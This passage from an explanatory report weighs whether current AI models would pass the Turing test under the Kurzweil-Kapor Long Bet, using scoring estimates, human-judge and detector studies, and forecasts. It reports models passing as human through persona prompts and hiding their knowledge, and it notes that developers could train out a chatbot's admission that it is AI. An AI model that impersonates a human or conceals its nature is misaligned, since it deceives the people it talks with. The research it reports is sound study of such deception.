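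The Rank Order Test is harder. Even a perfect imitator, which judges could only rank at random, would pass it just 56% of the time. If the judges name whichever candidate they ranked last as the machine, its chance of passing the whole trial is also 56%.

A machine that seems more human than most people would do better. To estimate how much better, assume that each judge ranks the candidates by picking the most human-seeming one, then the next, and so on. Also assume that the judges decide independently and that the computer has the same odds against each foil as it had against a human witness in the studies. A 73% win rate then gives a 90% chance of passing a trial, and GPT-5's 59% gives a 71% chance.

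The same method shows how lenient the bet's rules could be toward a weaker machine. A machine that interrogators picked as the human only 30% of the time, the level in Turing's forecast, would pass 24% of trials. It would have a 56% chance of passing at least one trial in a session of three, and on a literal reading of the rules, one pass might be enough.

The scoring would probably not stop GPT-4.5 from passing if it could keep its win rate, but it is doubtful that it could. Its win rate already depended on who was asking the questions, and the bet would change the judges, the human foils and the length of the conversation at once.

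A win rate far above 50% is also less secure than it looks, because judges could learn to recognize the computer's character. One commenter on Manifold pointed out that the interrogators would have done better to pick at random. Reversing every choice would have made them right 73% of the time. A judge who had read the studies could get a similar advantage by suspecting any candidate who sounded like a shy young person and used a lot of slang. The computer's developers could respond by changing the character, but then they could no longer rely on the old character's result.

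### Would a current model pass?

The 15-minute games are the best reason to think a model might pass the bet's test, since GPT-5 and LLaMa still seemed human in games three times as long as the original ones.

In a study from Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail a three-party test in Finnish, because LLMs learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 participants questioned a person and the model, then decided which was the person. Seventeen (47%) were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count either way, so the model passed.

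The typical judge in these games asked only five questions. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, compared with the bet's two hours, and each participant also had to answer someone else's questions on the same screen during that time. The sample is also small enough that judges who could pick the human two times out of three might still have produced this result by chance.

The Finnish study is more informative about coaching. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In the Jones and Bergen games, models given a plain description of the task mostly failed to work out how to seem human. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently managed it, which weakens the objection that success depends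 on a researcher's script.

The way the Finnish judges reached their decisions gives Kapor some support. Those who relied on language did worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Those who relied on memories, feelings or tastes were right somewhat more often than they were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an LLM knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that questions about human experience were among the least effective. The results may differ because climbers know in detail what a real answer sounds like. Judges in the bet could also choose to ask about whatever they know best.

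People find newer models harder to detect. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), more than 3,800 people saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. On a scale where zero means guessing, their score for picking the human answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. But when GPT-5 was the judge, it scored 2.01. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors told the two sources apart with 93% accuracy. GPT-5's answers therefore still differed from human ones in ways most readers missed, though the study tested single answers, not conversations.

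The chats from the five-minute games contain such signals too. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from those games and asked them which witness was human. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of LLM text, was right 89% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 78%, and the original interrogators 55%.

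The detailed results give Kapor less reason to expect that a good enough judge would catch the machine. When the AI had a persona prompt, Claude's accuracy dropped from 96% to 59%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%. The accuracy of GPTZero, a detector, did not drop. Claude and GPT-5.5 judged the conversations by their meaning, much as a person would, and the persona hid most of the signs they were looking for. The remaining signs were mainly statistical, and a human reader may be unable to see them. The bet's judges could not use a detector to find them, because the rules exclude anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced. However, the bet's judges could question the candidates, while the automated judges only read conversations in which other people had asked the questions. Hager and colleagues also found no simple relationship between a conversation's length and how easy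 it was to judge, although they had few long conversations.

A current model would also have to hide its strengths. Bergen told UC San Diego that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can, so the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Speed is easy to disguise, and Jones and Bergen delayed each AI message according to its length. Knowledge is harder to disguise because every answer has to fit what the model's character would plausibly know. Over two hours, the model has many more chances to get this wrong, and a judge needs to notice only one or two clear mistakes.

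Developers also train commercial chatbots to say that they are AI. In the five-minute games, interrogators asked directly whether the witness was human 19% of the time, and the prompts were evidently enough to keep GPT-4.5 in character. A judge with two hours could keep asking. A developer who wanted to win the bet could train this behavior out of the model, so it is more of an obstacle for everyday chatbots than for the technology.

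No published study appears to have given judges two hours with each candidate. Jones and Bergen call for expert interrogators, rewards for correct judgments, practice with feedback, and tests of an hour or more. Any of these changes could lower the models' win rates, and the bet's committee is free to adopt all of them.

A well-prompted current model would probably have a good chance of passing a trial if the committee picked judges like the people on Prolific. The existing studies don't support a confident prediction either way for judges who had prepared and wanted to expose the model.

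### What Kurzweil and Kapor have said

Kurzweil has not claimed victory in any recent public statement that has come to light. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (June 2024), he kept to 2029 for the Turing test but added that it "probably will happen sooner than that". Wink also treats the bet as open in *The Singularity is Nearer*, a blog post about Kurzweil's 2024 book of the same name. He writes that existing bots have passed the test "as we once knew it", and that AI now has to play dumb to fool people because it is too quick and knows too much, but he says the bet is about a more rigorous test.

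Kurzweil's statements since the GPT-4.5 study are less specific. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he was standing by his decades-old forecast for around 2029 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness* quoted him as saying that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done". That is a large claim about AI, but he did not mention the bet or the Turing test.

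Kapor does not seem to have commented publicly on the bet since 2023. He ended his original essay, which is still on the bet's page, by saying that he looked forward to comparing notes with Kurzweil in 2029. His silence is no evidence that he has accepted defeat, though it doesn't show that he is unimpressed by LLMs either.

### What forecasters expect

The latest available forecasts date from 2025, before Jones and Bergen published the 15-minute games. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85%. They had put it at about 88% when Manifold opened its market on a high-quality Turing test, before the GPT-4.5 study appeared, so the study seems to have done little to change forecasters' minds about the bet.

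Traders on Manifold were less confident, giving Kurzweil a 60% chance in July 2025. On 24 November 2025, the page for another Manifold market, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, listed a 52% chance on a related question about whether AI would pass the bet's test by the end of 2029.

These forecasts are about an event, and a capable machine may never be tested. Kurzweil could lose even if a capable model exists, because its developer declines to enter it or because it has bad luck with three judges. He could also win with a model that careful judges would usually catch, if the committee picks lenient judges or counts a single successful trial. Manifold's market on Kurzweil's chances resolves according to the Long Now Foundation's announcement, so a concession by Kapor could settle it without any machine having taken the test.

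Another forecast does not depend on the bet's committee. As of October 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was 10 May 2029. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033, which implies a chance of between 50% and 75% by the end of 2029. That is lower than the 85% for the bet. The comparison is rough because the two groups of forecasters differ, but the lower figure makes sense. The bet requires long interviews but not informed judges, and it leaves more to luck.
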